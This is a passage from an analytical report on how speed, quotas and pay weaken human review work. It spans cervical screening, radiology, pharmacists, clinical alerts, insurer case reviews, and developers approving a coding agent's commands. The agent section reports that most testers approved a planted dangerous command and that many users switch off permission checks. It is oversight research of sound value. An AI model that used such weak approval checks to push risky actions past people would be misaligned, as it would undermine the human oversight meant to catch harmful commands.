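Few laboratories seem to have worked at 200 slides a day per technologist. In a survey of 31 laboratories that the task force used, all the hospital laboratories averaged 100 or fewer. Among the other laboratories, 42% averaged more than 100, and none averaged more than 140. The survey covered about 5% of the country's technologists, with little participation from the large commercial laboratories, where pressure for speed may be greatest.

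### Three technologists at three speeds

In *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (2010), Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested speeds within that range with three technologists at an Indiana laboratory that handled about 90,000 cervical tests a year. The technologists had 2.5, 7.5 and 18.5 years of experience and differed in their usual speed. Over eight weeks they screened 9,667 slides with the ThinPrep machine, and the laboratory's other technologists rechecked every slide.

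For the first three weeks the technologists worked at their usual pace. For the next three they went as fast as they felt was safe. In the last two weeks, the researchers asked each of them to aim for about 15% more slides than in the second phase, and stressed that this was an expectation, not a quota. Nobody told them how to speed up. The researchers also relieved them of all other duties, including a check of patient details that normally took about a minute per slide.

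| | First phase | Last phase |
|---|---:|---:|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Hours of screening per day | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| Slides read in full | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides screened in the phase | 2,795 | 3,107 |
| Missed abnormal slides that colleagues found | 11 | 21 |

The technologists saved 78 seconds per slide. Elsheikh and colleagues attribute this to fewer full readings and less time on the fields. If a full reading takes 4.8 minutes, doing 5.1 fewer per 100 slides saves only about 15 seconds per slide, so most of the saving must have come from spending less time on the fields.

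In interviews four days after the study ended, the technologists said they had stopped glancing outside the edges of the 22 fields, which their laboratory normally encouraged. They had treated mild changes as normal when these would usually have prompted a full reading, and had stopped showing difficult slides to colleagues because it took too long. Two of them worked with a timer. They were moving so fast that they sometimes could not tell whether the yeast they remembered was on the current slide or one from two slides earlier.

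These effects occurred without an imposed quota because the technologists set their own quotas and kept to them. They said keeping up the pace had become their main task and they had thought less about patients, which made them feel guilty. They felt "mentally abused", needed frequent rests and became unfriendly to their coworkers. They had been comfortable in the first phase, but none thought they could routinely keep up the later speeds.

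The fastest phase was well within the legal workload limit. With a fifth of slides read in full, 118.5 slides count as about 83 under the 2010 rule.

### The arithmetic of the main result

Elsheikh and colleagues report that the technologists found abnormalities on 10.4% of slides in the first phase and 8.3% in the last, a statistically significant fall (p < .001). However, their own counts give higher rates for the last phase. The three technologists' individual counts of abnormal slides (76, 82 and 109) add up to 267 of 3,107, or 8.6%, while the combined results list 300, or 9.7%. The fall from 10.4% is still statistically significant with 267 abnormal slides (p is about .02), but not with 300 (p is about .33).

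The higher count seems more likely to be right. The combined results list 176 slides with atypical cells of uncertain meaning, 68 with low-grade abnormalities and 24 with high-grade ones. These already add up to 268, and the total should also include another category, atypical cells that might be high-grade. The percentages printed for the last phase mostly fit a total of about 3,600 slides, so Elsheikh and colleagues may have divided by the wrong number. The same problem affects the share of slides with atypical cells. The printed percentages show a fall from 6.7% to 4.9%, but the counts show a fall only to 5.7%, which is no longer significant (p is about .10).

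There is also a smaller discrepancy in speed. The technologists averaged 16.3 slides an hour in the last phase, which would give 109 slides in a 6.7-hour day, not 118.5, though both figures are above 100.

The rechecking is better evidence that speed did harm. Colleagues who rechecked the slides found 11 misses from the first phase and 21 from the last, equal to 3.8% and 7.0% of the abnormal findings. This rise falls just short of statistical significance (p = .08). Elsheikh and colleagues point out that rechecking finds only about 30% of misses, triple the numbers to allow for that, and report that the difference then becomes highly significant. Tripling is a fair way to estimate how many slides the technologists missed, but not to test significance, because multiplying any set of counts by three makes the difference look more certain without adding evidence. The tripled counts imply that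 the technologists caught roughly 90% of abnormal slides at their usual pace and 83% at the fastest.

Some of the atypical slides that the technologists stopped reporting may have been false alarms, which would make the drop less worrying. Laboratories test patients with atypical cells for the high-risk types of human papillomavirus (HPV), which cause nearly all cervical cancers. The share of atypical slides that came from HPV-positive patients rose from 47.6% to 58.6%. Elsheikh and colleagues take this as a sign that the hurried technologists wanted more evidence before calling a slide abnormal, as people in the luggage experiment did. Atypical slides from HPV-positive patients held steady as a share of all slides, at 3.2% in the first phase and 3.3% in the last. The drop was entirely in HPV-negative slides, where a missed call matters much less.

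### The FocalPoint study and other evidence

Levi and colleagues repeated the experiment at a second laboratory, with three other technologists and the FocalPoint machine. According to Elsheikh's presentation, slides per day rose from 76.7 to 114.1 over six weeks, and minutes per slide fell from 5.5 to 3.7. The share of slides read in full fell from 38% to 19%, which would account for about half of the time saved. Abnormal findings fell from 15.5% to 10.5%, a much larger drop than in the ThinPrep study.

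The figures for missed cases are also inconsistent. The presentation reports a rise from 1% to 6.9% and describes it as a 60% increase, but that rise is almost sevenfold. A 60% increase ending at 6.9% would have started near 4.3%. Misses rose in either case, but the size of the increase can't be reliably estimated from this study.

Both studies put the slow phase first and the fast phase last. If fewer women with abnormalities came for screening in the later weeks, or if the technologists were getting tired of the study, the results would look like an effect of speed. A change in patients explains the missed slides less well, because it would not by itself make technologists miss a larger share of the abnormalities present. The technologists also knew that colleagues would recheck everything, which may have made them less careful. They had only two weeks to adapt to the highest speed, so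 the harm might shrink with practice, but it might also grow, since the ThinPrep group doubted they could go on.

Other research also links faster screening to fewer detected abnormalities, but it has different weaknesses. Lane (2011), in *Imaging systems, workload limits, and screening accuracy*, summarises a study that followed four technologists for eight months without asking anyone to speed up. Two of them worked faster in the afternoon than in the morning and found significantly fewer abnormal slides. Tiredness could explain part of the drop in detection.

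*Assessment of manual workload limits in gynecologic cytology* compares three large trials that had disagreed about whether automated screening helps. Automated screening detected 81% as many abnormal slides as technologists reading by eye when the technologists read no more than 50 slides a day, in under six hours and with at least six minutes per slide. It detected 107% as many when the technologists' work was not restricted in this way. Part of the machines' apparent advantage in the trials came from comparing them with people who were reading too quickly. The groups compared may have differed in other ways, but they included far more than six technologists.

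The agreement is less independent than it looks. Elsheikh also co-wrote the FocalPoint study, and Andrew Renshaw, who wrote several of the reviews in this field, co-wrote the ThinPrep one. Both sat on the task force that based its advice on this evidence. The case that speed causes misses is still fairly strong, because it rests on several kinds of study and on the technologists' own accounts of what they skipped, but the case for any particular number of slides is much weaker.

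### The advice to stay below 70

Elsheikh (2015) describes Renshaw's review of studies that compared the ThinPrep machine with reading by eye. Renshaw identified three ranges of workload. Below 60 slides a day, workload did not affect accuracy. Between 60 and 103, technologists with the machine consistently found more high-grade abnormalities than those without it. Above 103, that advantage disappeared. Every slide counts as one in these ranges, whether or not anybody read it in full.

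The best pace also depends on how many slides are abnormal, since those take longer to read. Renshaw and Elsheikh (2011), in *Predicting screening sensitivity from workload in gynecologic cytology*, therefore measure workload as the number of slides multiplied by the share that are abnormal. With the ThinPrep machine, detection starts to fall when this figure passes about 7 a day, or 70 slides if 10% are abnormal. For people reading certain kinds of slide by eye, it starts to fall at as few as 30 slides a day. They warn that individual technologists probably vary widely around these figures.

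The task force that the American Society of Cytopathology set up in 2009 issued its advice in 2011. Elsheikh, Austin and colleagues (2013), in *American society of cytopathology workload recommendations for automated pap test screening*, call the existing limits "extremely high". They recommend that a laboratory's technologists average no more than 70 slides a day and spend no more than seven hours of an eight-hour shift on screening, with two paid breaks and a lunch break. They also recommend that technologists read in full at least 15% of slides or twice the percentage found to be abnormal, whichever is higher. This minimum makes it harder to gain speed by skipping full readings.

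The task force's limit of 70 uses the FDA's 2010 count, so it is easy to mistake for 70 actual slides. Elsheikh gives the example of a technologist who checks 100 slides and reads 20 of them in full. The 80 fields-only slides count as half a slide each and the other 20 as one and a half each, for a total of 70. The recommended limit is therefore about 100 actual slides, near the end of Renshaw's second range. By the FDA's count, the technologists in the ThinPrep study started at about 66 and finished at about 83, so the limit falls between their comfortable pace and their fastest one. The limit is also an average for the whole laboratory, so some technologists can exceed it.

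Several professional societies endorsed the recommendations. Another consultant, Gill, told the federal advisory committee that almost any reduction in the workload limit would be an improvement, but that changing the numbers alone would not be enough (*Automated Cytology Workload*, 2012).

### Limits since then, and AI screening

Regulators have not adopted the 70-slide limit. Hologic's labelling for the 22-field machine still sets a maximum of 100 counted slides and warns never to use it as a target or an expectation of daily productivity. Federal rules also require supervisors to set a limit for each technologist and reassess it every six months. In practice, supervisors usually seem to choose the maximum. Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspected laboratories, estimated in Paxton's article that 95% to 99% of technologists had that limit.

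New York State's limit of 80 cervical slides a day, or 96 for experienced technologists with special approval, is stricter than the federal one. The most recent proposal, from August 2026, would raise the state's limit to 100 for everyone and delete the approval procedure, according to the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026). Both limits fall proportionally when a person spends fewer hours examining slides, so someone who screens for seven hours could go from 70 slides to 87.

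Hologic's Genius system, which reached the US market in 2024, replaces the microscope fields of earlier systems with a gallery of cell images that an AI algorithm picks from a digital scan of the slide. FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* describes five rows of six images, with six more available in each row. The reviewer must look through the whole gallery before deciding, and may look anywhere else on the scanned slide. In the approval trial, reviewers using the system caught 81.5% of slides with high-grade abnormalities or cancer, compared with 74.0% by eye, but raised more false alarms. These figures come from Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), which tells supervisors to set individual workload limits for the new system too.

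Reviewers work much faster with the gallery. Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy*, had two pairs of technologists and pathologists review 1,500 cases on both systems in a simulated setting. Technologists took an average of 64.8 seconds per case with the gallery and 133.2 with the 22 fields. The gallery time averages about 2.2 seconds for each of the 30 images, less than the task force's 2.4 seconds a field, though an image of a cell or a cluster probably takes less time to judge than a whole field. Gallery users identified 74 of the 87 cases that the laboratory had originally reported as abnormal, and 22-field users identified 66, but the difference was not significant. Gallery users also agreed less often with the original negative results.

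Murphy's laboratory then adopted the system for real work. Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time*, analysed 512,177 cases from before and after the change. The average technologist's output rose from 74.5 cases a day to 94.7, and the laboratory handled the same daily volume with 8.1 technologists instead of 10.4. Four junior technologists who screened only cervical cases roughly doubled their output, one of them from 61 cases a day to 122. Abnormal findings rose from about 4.9% of cases to 6.4%, whereas in the two earlier studies they fell as people worked faster.

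The increase in findings is encouraging, and a better tool may well let people work faster without missing more. The increase doesn't prove this, because Weatherhead and colleagues did not check the findings against biopsies and acknowledge that some of the rise may reflect people learning a new system. Any false alarms among the additional findings could also hide an increase in misses. Hologic employees co-wrote both studies. Neither study varied the pace while keeping the machine the same, so a supervisor setting a limit for the new system cannot learn from them how many cases a day are too many.

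## Evidence from hospitals and from software approvals

Outside cervical screening, most workplace research on speed comes from radiology, and in most of it the radiologists had no automated output to check. In terms of the simple model given earlier, these studies show how hurry affects *h*, the reviewer's own accuracy, but not *w*, the share of outputs the reviewer accepts unexamined. Newer records from hospitals with AI tools and from developers approving a coding agent's commands provide evidence about *w*, but the pace of work varies in hardly any of them.

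### Reading scans at twice the usual speed

In a pilot experiment published in 2015, researchers timed five radiologists at a teaching hospital to find each one's normal pace. Each radiologist then reported on 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at that pace and on 12 others, of similar difficulty, twice as fast. They made major misses in 6 of 60 scans (10%) at normal speed and 16 of 60 (27%) at double speed (p = .032), and four of the five did worse when hurried. With so few scans, the true rise in the miss rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 30 percentage points.

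In Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, Muroff and Berlin object that much of the research on reading speed and errors uses a few radiologists reading a few scans. They accept such studies as pilots but not as a basis for conclusions about radiologists in general.

Researchers who start from known errors and check how long the readings took get a different result. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?*, Lazic found that 27 CT reports containing errors took an average of 25.8 minutes, compared with 25.0 minutes for similar reports without errors. For 30 X-rays, the averages were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes. Neither difference was significant.

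Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated With Neuroradiologic Diagnostic Errors*, made the same comparison on a larger scale. They matched 564 misread brain and spine scans with 1,019 that had not been misread, by scan type and radiologist. Radiologists spent an average of 16.3 minutes on the misread scans and 14.8 on the others. That difference was not statistically significant on its own, but longer reading was significantly linked to error once the analysis accounted for other factors, such as how busy the shift was.

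Difficult scans take longer to read and also produce more errors, so these findings don't show that slow reading is dangerous or that fast reading is safe. A radiologist who spends 20 minutes on a scan that needed 30 has hurried, but the records show a slow reading. The double-speed experiment avoids this problem because the researchers set the reading speed and balanced the difficulty of the scans.

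### Error rates on busy shifts

In *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024) counted 643 errors among more than 250,000 scans read in Ivanovic's department between 2014 and 2020. The errors came from the department's database, which records those found in reports that radiologists later amended and in random checks, in which each radiologist reviews three scans per shift. The researchers grouped the errors by how many scans the radiologist had read that shift. The last column below shows the time available per scan in a nine-hour shift without breaks, though some shifts were shorter or longer.

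| Scans read in the shift | Errors found per 1,000 scans | Minutes available per scan |
|---|---:|---:|
| 24 or fewer | 1.59 | 22 or more |
| 25 to 66 | 2.44 | 8 to 22 |
| 67 to 90 | 3.03 | 6 to 8 |
| 91 or more | 2.07 | under 6 |

Few shifts reached 91 scans, so the lower rate in the last row may be due to chance. The lowest rate in any grouping was 1.34, on shifts of 19 scans or fewer. Ivanovic and colleagues write that the rate at 67 to 90 scans, 3.03, was 226% higher than this, but it was 2.26 times as high, or 126% higher. They also write that limiting shifts to 19 scans could cut errors by 57%, but going from the overall rate of 2.36 to 1.34 would be a cut of 43%.

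The researchers chose the boundaries between groups by searching for the most significant differences, which makes the statistical evidence look stronger than it is. A department therefore shouldn't treat 19 as a natural threshold. The general rise in errors with volume is more believable than any particular cut-off. The 2023 comparison also found more errors on busier shifts, but it used the same department's database, so it is not independent confirmation.

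Junior doctors may be affected more. According to Radiology Business, Wildman-Tobriner and colleagues found that radiology residents had nearly three times the odds of a miss on higher-volume shifts.

The largest study gives much weaker evidence about volume than it first seems to. *Effect of Shift Schedule and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy* covers 2.9 million examinations at a company whose radiologists read scans remotely, with 4,294 major errors. Shifts with a major error averaged 119 examinations, while all shifts averaged 68. But a shift of 200 examinations offers ten times as many chances to err as a shift of 20. Even if speed did no harm and every examination carried the same small risk, shifts with errors would tend to be busy ones. Their expected average would be roughly:

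**mean volume + (standard deviation² ÷ mean volume)**

With a standard deviation of 60.2, this comes to 67.6 + (60.2² ÷ 67.6), or about 121. The actual figure of 119 is therefore about what one would expect if volume had no effect on the risk per examination. The Ivanovic study does not have this problem because it divides errors by the number of scans.

### Tired radiologists and fast radiologists

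In CT colonography, a radiologist searches scans of the bowel for cancers and for polyps, which are growths that can become cancerous. The work is repetitive, and most results are normal. Obaro, Plumb and colleagues (2019), in *Computed tomographic colonography*, examined 5,191 of these scans read by seven radiologists at two English hospitals, neither of which routinely used computer-aided detection. Radiologists correctly reported a polyp or cancer in 12.3% of patients on their first scan of the day, but in only 7.6% from the fifth scan on.

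The radiologists reported fewer polyps later in the day, but the share of followed-up positive findings that proved right stayed at about 90%. Both hospitals normally read scans in date order, which makes it less likely that the patients with polyps came first, although urgent cases may sometimes have been read sooner.

At one hospital, radiologists spent an average of 19.9 minutes on a normal scan when it was the first of the day and 16.4 minutes when it was the fifth or later. At the other, the average time stayed the same. Obaro and colleagues found a similar decline in detection at both hospitals, so faster reading can't explain all of it, and tiredness or boredom probably contributed. Radiologists who generally read more slowly also found slightly more polyps, but with only seven radiologists, this could reflect skill or temperament.

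Speed and tiredness are hard to separate, even in experiments. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* reports that in four experiments with timing records, covering mammograms, bone X-rays and lung scans, readers cut their time per case by 9% to 23% over a session. Readers also seem to hurry as they tire, perhaps because they want to finish. At the remote-reading company, errors peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours of a shift, but the number of errors in each hour also depends on how many scans people read in that hour.

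### Whether AI aids give radiologists more time

An AI aid that shortens each reading could relieve this pressure, or the department could fill the saved time with more scans. Demand makes the second outcome likely. At one large Dutch hospital, radiologists' on-call workload, weighted for complexity, roughly quadrupled between January 2006 and January 2020, mainly because doctors ordered more CT scans. Bruls and Kwee (2020), in *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours*, report that the hospital added no radiologists to the on-call rota. They did not measure errors.

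*The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* estimates how many hours AI will save and concludes that growth in imaging will probably add more hours of work than AI saves. Many of its assumptions come from the author's own experience, because few reliable measurements exist.

Measured time savings vary. *Chest CT AI Software Facilitates Nearly 15 Percent Reduction in Reporting Time* (Hall, 2026) describes a study in which software for finding lung nodules cut the median reporting time by more than three minutes. If a department used a 15% saving entirely for extra scans, each radiologist would read about 18% more scans in the same hours, with no additional time for any of them. AuntMinnie notes in its coverage of chest CT research that researchers still need to test whether such savings leave accuracy intact. It also quotes an editorial by the radiologist Tae Iwasawa, who wants hospitals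 to use the time for better reports rather than simply to read more examinations with fewer people.

When an AI model drafted X-ray reports at Northwestern University, documentation became 15.5% more efficient with no fall in accuracy, according to Morton's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting*.

Results differed between two Beijing hospitals in *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency* (2026). The paper analyses 185,044 CT reports by 74 radiologists, comparing chest scans, where they had AI help, with other scans, where they did not. At one hospital, the AI saved 1.37 minutes per report. At the other, reports took 0.90 minutes longer, which was not a significant change. Combining the hospitals gives an increase of 0.86 minutes, but this figure is probably misleading. Chest reports were already slower at the hospital where the AI saved time, and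 that hospital's share of them rose from 21% before the AI arrived to 75% afterwards. The combined average would therefore have risen even if the AI had changed nothing.

AI aids can also slow radiologists down. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, points out in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that radiologists must track down everything a detection tool flags and decide which findings are real. In a survey of people who work in lung cancer screening, 17 of 34 said that AI had not changed their workload and 11 said it had reduced it, according to *Impact of lung cancer screening on the workload of radiology professionals*.

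*Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) describes a review of 48 studies of AI and efficiency in medical imaging. Most of the studies that measured time reported a saving, but pooled analyses of the comparable studies found no saving, and more than half of the 48 had actual or potential conflicts of interest. Findings on burnout are also mixed. In one Chinese survey of 6,726 radiologists, burnout was slightly more common among AI users (40.9%) than non-users (38.6%), and the risk was higher still for AI users with heavy workloads. In another, radiologists who had used AI for longer reported less burnout.

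None of this research shows that departments systematically raise targets when AI saves time. However, Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) predicts that some AI tools will increase the volume and pace of radiologists' work. An organisation that buys such a tool to shorten its queue has an obvious reason to allow that increase.

### Five years of disagreements with an AI

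The best multi-year record of radiologists working with an automated output comes from a large American hospital system. Its AI checks scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. When it detects one, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert with the suspicious area highlighted. The radiologist still reads the scan and makes the diagnosis.

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists from before and after the introduction of an AI that detects clots. Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and about 12% by the second. The median radiologist's rejection rate fell from around 20% to zero. When the AI found no clot, radiologists disagreed only 2% to 3% of the time throughout.

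Over the same period, the average number of these scans per radiologist rose from 5.3 a month to 10.4. These two facts together don't establish that busier radiologists stopped checking. Ten scans a month is a small part of a radiologist's work, so the increase is a poor measure of how busy anyone was on a given day. The number of radiologists signing these reports also fell from 309 to 187, so the change may partly reflect who was assigned the scans.

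Radiologists who read the most of these scans agreed with the AI's positive findings about as often as those who read the fewest, in 83% to 85% of cases. Radiologists disagreed with the AI slightly less often at night (15.4%) than during the day (18.5%), but the difference was not significant. Neither comparison measures how many scans a radiologist had to read per hour.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues leave open whether the fall in rejections came from learning or from automation bias. Radiologists may have discovered that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped looking for its mistakes. Hospitals may also have encouraged agreement for fear of lawsuits. Distinguishing these explanations would require an independent diagnosis for each scan the AI flagged, but follow-up scans within 30 days exist for fewer than 4% of patients.

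Death rates did not change noticeably, which is reassuring, but they are a blunt measure. Radiologists did not confirm the AI's positive findings on 1.7% of scans. Even if every one of these was a missed clot, and each miss raised the patient's risk of death by 20 percentage points (roughly the gap between treated and untreated patients), the overall death rate would be only about a third of a percentage point higher, against a 30-day rate of 5%. The time from order to diagnosis also stayed near 3.6 hours, but that includes waiting for the scan and for a radiologist, so the examination could easily have become shorter without noticeably changing the total.

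### Drug orders, alerts and drafted messages

Hospital pharmacists check medication orders before the drugs reach patients. Gorbach and colleagues (2015) compared pharmacists' errors with their workload over a year at a large medical centre in Houston. Fifty pharmacists verified about 1.9 million orders, and the hospital recorded 92 errors that they had let through, or about 5 per 100,000 orders. The error rate was higher when pharmacists verified more orders per shift. The count includes only errors that somebody noticed and reported, so the true rate must be higher. The study shows that volume can weaken a review stage, but not that it increases deference to a machine, because the pharmacists were mainly checking other people's decisions.

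With drug and safety alerts, by contrast, the clinician has already made a decision and the software suggests changing it. In a 2017 study of 112 primary care clinicians, Ancker and colleagues found that the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same patient visit. It also fell by 10% with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. People often call this alert fatigue.

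A clinician may be right to dismiss an alert, because many alerts are irrelevant to the patient. Like an override rate, the share of alerts heeded therefore doesn't distinguish good decisions from bad ones. Patients who set off many reminders also tend to be sicker, and the doctor may sensibly deal with the most urgent problem first. But a clinician who has learned to dismiss alerts quickly will sometimes dismiss one that matters, and the volume of alerts would have caused that error even if the number of patients per hour had not changed.

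Reviewing AI-drafted messages is closer to the kind of review this report covers, because the doctor must approve a finished text. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors answered patients' messages using AI-written drafts, some of which contained planted errors. The doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged. The experiment shows how weak this kind of check can be, but not how much hurry contributes, because it did not compare faster and slower work. Doctors with a full inbox at the end of a clinic would probably not do better.

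### Approving a coding agent's commands

Developers who use a coding agent may face dozens or hundreds of permission requests in a day. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), published by Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, describes an experiment on how people answer these requests. In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

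Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it came early in a session, and about 5% of the time when it came after 50 or more other requests. Mackworth found a similar decline in people watching for rare signals, but from a much higher starting level. Most testers missed the command even when they had seen few requests before it, so repetition can explain only part of the failure.

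Repetition may not explain the whole decline either. A tester who approves requests without reading them gets through more of them, so the people who reached 50 requests may have been less careful from the start. To rule this out, researchers would have to choose each tester's number of earlier requests at random and count the people who never reached that number.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the test concerned dangerous commands. Like the volunteers in other experiments, they had little to lose by approving a bad command, since the code was not their own. They also had no manager counting their approvals. The comparison by session length concerns how many requests people had already seen, so it would be wrong to cite it as a measured effect of an employer's speed target.

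Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the figures when it announced that automated checks would replace most of these requests by default. This is a reason to want the experiment repeated by someone without such an interest, though it doesn't make the count of 143 wrong.

In real use, people approved 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone cannot show how many dangerous ones people approved. It also covers only the requests that people still received, and people who can turn off review often do when it becomes too tedious. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule to allow some commands without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off.

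The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting a task, so developers evidently don't approve everything by reflex. Plans arrive less often than permission requests, and they concern the work the developer wants done. But the two figures aren't comparable measures of vigilance, because a developer may reject a sound plan just to have the work done differently, and agents may produce flawed plans more often than dangerous commands.

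### Reviewing the code that agents write

Approving commands is the first check. The second usually comes when a developer submits finished work as a pull request, a set of changes that a colleague reviews before it is added to the main program. If agents help developers write more code, their colleagues have more to review. Among Anthropic's business customers, those who had switched to automated approval of commands submitted about 25% more pull requests. They may already have been more productive, but any increase the switch caused would move work from approving commands to reviewing code.

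Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software teams, reported in 2025 that teams with heavy AI use merged 98% more pull requests than others and that their review times were 91% longer. Faros has an interest in showing that such problems exist, and the longer review times may consist mostly of waiting in a queue. Longer waits would show that reviewers have become the bottleneck, but not whether they catch fewer errors, and a queue can form because reviewers refuse to hurry. It would be more worrying for quality if a team's code output doubled while its review times stayed short and its number of reviewers stayed the same. Checking whether that team misses more errors would require tracing later faults back to the changes that introduced them and comparing the fault rate before and after the team started using agents.

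### Why busy days are different days

Busy days can bring harder cases as well as more of them. A hospital, for example, may be busy because of an outbreak or a run of road accidents. Reviewers would then make more mistakes on those days even if they had as much time as they wanted for each case.

The mix of cases can also hide some of the harm of working fast. Ivanovic and colleagues suggest that radiologists may reach very high volumes on shifts with many simple or normal scans. If so, the busiest shifts had the easiest scans, and the same pace on average scans would have produced more errors than were recorded. The study did not adjust for complexity, so the overall direction of its bias is unknown.

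Staffing varies along with volume, and a short-staffed department may use less experienced staff as well as asking everyone to work longer. In the 2023 comparison by Ivanovic and colleagues, errors were more likely at weekends but had no measurable link with the number of scans within weekends, so something else about weekends was probably causing them. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* lists staff shortages, excess workload, inadequate equipment, poor lighting and constant repetition as causes of error, and several of these can occur on the same shift.

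Interruptions are especially hard to detect in the records. Several of the radiology studies estimate reading time as the gap between one finished report and the next. If a colleague phones for ten minutes in the middle of a scan, this method counts the call as reading time, although the radiologist stopped reading, lost their place and had to start again. Such calls are more common on busy days. An interrupted radiologist can therefore appear slow and careful in the records while having less uninterrupted time for each scan than usual.

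Busy days may also affect how many errors are found. In most of these workplaces, errors are known only because a colleague noticed them, and colleagues have less time to notice them when the whole department is busy. A fall in reported errors during a busy month could therefore mean only that colleagues noticed fewer of them.

The 2023 comparison matched scans by radiologist and type, which removes some of these differences, but other differences between busy and quiet days remain. Among the hospital studies here, only the experiment with five radiologists deliberately set the pace and kept the difficulty of the work the same.

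## How targets, pay and staffing change the way people review

Hospital records rarely show why people worked at the pace they did. In some other workplaces, managers set the pace, and former staff, internal documents and court filings describe how people responded. Journalists and lawyers gathered most of this evidence. It explains fairly well how a numerical target changes a reviewer's behaviour, but it includes few measurements of the errors that followed.

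### When an average becomes a quota

Debby Day was a medical director at the American health insurer Cigna, one of the doctors who decide whether the company will pay for treatment. She reviewed requests that Cigna's nurses wanted to deny or were unsure about. She was checking people's work rather than a machine's, but *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients' Cases Too Quickly* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes in unusual detail how Cigna managed that work.

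Cigna gave each type of case a "handle time". In early 2022 this was four minutes for a prior authorization (a request to approve treatment in advance) and two to five minutes for most drug requests. Cigna told the reporters that a handle time was the average time its doctors took, but Day and others understood it as the most time they should spend. Many cases take longer than average even when everyone works well, and treating the average as a limit makes each of them count as a failure. If slower doctors then speed up to meet the average, the average falls, and any new handle time based on it will be harder to meet.

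A monthly spreadsheet, which Cigna sent to more than 70 doctors, gave each of them a score. Cigna would not explain how it calculated the score, but Rucker and Armstrong found a formula that reproduced 87% of the scores and came within one or two percentage points of nearly all the others:

**score = (cases × handle time, added up over all types of case) ÷ time worked**

At the 2022 handle time of four minutes per prior authorization, a doctor has to finish 120 in eight hours to score 100%. In October 2020 Cigna put Day on an improvement plan under which she could lose her job if she scored below 70%. At the 2022 handle time, a 70% score means 84 cases a day, or one every 5.7 minutes. A doctor who spends 24 minutes sorting out one confused file loses the credit for five other cases, whether or not the extra work prevents a wrongful denial. Day says she found several such files, including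 one in which a nurse had recommended refusing an ultrasound of the neck when the injury was to the hip.

Cigna disputes much of this. It says that the figure was not a productivity score, that the reporters' copy of the spreadsheet was inaccurate, and that it mainly used the spreadsheet to make sure it had enough doctors. It also says that managers might discuss the figure with a doctor who was far out of line with colleagues. In a 2019 email, Day's manager told her that "transaction volume" was a factor in raises, bonuses and stock awards. Cigna says it did not tie doctors' pay to denials or handle times. The email is good evidence of what Day's manager told her, but not of how Cigna worked out anyone's pay.

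A figure can act as a quota without any threat attached, as when the cervical screening technologists turned an "expectation" into quotas of their own. Day and another former medical director at Cigna said some doctors there kept up by pasting in the nurse's denial wording and moving on, a habit known as "click and close". Cigna says it did not know the term and would not tolerate the practice. It also says that denials take longer than approvals, which Day and the other doctor dispute. Hurried doctors will wrongly refuse treatment if denying is quicker, and will approve treatment the plan does not cover if approving is quicker.

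### Pay per item

A careful reviewer loses wages under piece pay. Suppose a reviewer earns 50 cents an item and normally handles 60 an hour, for $30. If one item takes five minutes, the reviewer completes four fewer items that hour and earns $2 less. A reviewer on an hourly wage with a quota of 60 would fall four items behind instead. Unlike a quota, which stops mattering once the reviewer has met it, piece pay rewards every further item. California's early limit on assigned slides failed partly because technologists paid per slide volunteered for more.

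An employer might try to balance this by paying for accuracy too. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) tested a small bonus of this kind in the annotation experiment mentioned earlier. Participants checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. All of them received a fixed fee of £1.95, so anyone who finished sooner earned more per hour. Half could also win £0.75 for being among the most accurate 10%, but the bonus made no meaningful difference.

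Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or that participants were already doing their best at a difficult task. A one-in-ten chance of £0.75 is worth 7.5 pence on average, about 4% of the fee. The result is a reason to expect little from small accuracy prizes, but it is not evidence about larger ones or about what happens when an employer pays for speed.

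### When disagreeing takes longer than agreeing

The experiment also varied how much work it took to disagree with the AI. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a value to accept or flag as wrong. Half the participants only had to flag a wrong value, while the others also had to type the right one. The extra work led people to correct fewer of the AI's errors.

However, participants who had to type the right value also wrongly flagged fewer correct values. Overall accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics of the participants. Having to find the right value may have stopped people from flagging values on a vague suspicion. In a workplace where most outputs are right, the typing rule could therefore raise accuracy while letting more errors through, as hurried review did in the earlier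 example of 1,000 outputs.

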